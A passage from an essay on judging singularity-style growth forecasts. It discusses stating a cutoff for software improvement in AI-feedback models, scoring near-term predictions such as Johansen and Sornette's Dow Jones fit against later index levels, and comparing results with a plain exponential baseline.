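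Forecasters should also state where they expect the curve to end, and why. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate parameter from the returns to research. This lets a reader accept their view of the feedback but disagree about how much software can still improve. A cutoff can be a range, such as a shortest doubling time of one to three months. In the worked example, that range alone puts the thousandfold rise between 19 and 32 months away, even if growth never stops after reaching the shortest doubling time.

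Finally, near-term values let others score the forecast without waiting for t*. Johansen and Sornette's 2001 fit to the Dow Jones share index has its singularity in 2053, but they also forecast values of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The index was at about 11,000 when they made the fit. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, a few years later than forecast. It began 2026 at about 48,000, less than half the level forecast for that year.

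A fair test would compare a singularity model's forecast with that of a plain exponential fitted to the same data, because any growing curve is partly right when prices rise. It would also include growth rates, because these diverged from the 1960 population formula well before population levels did.
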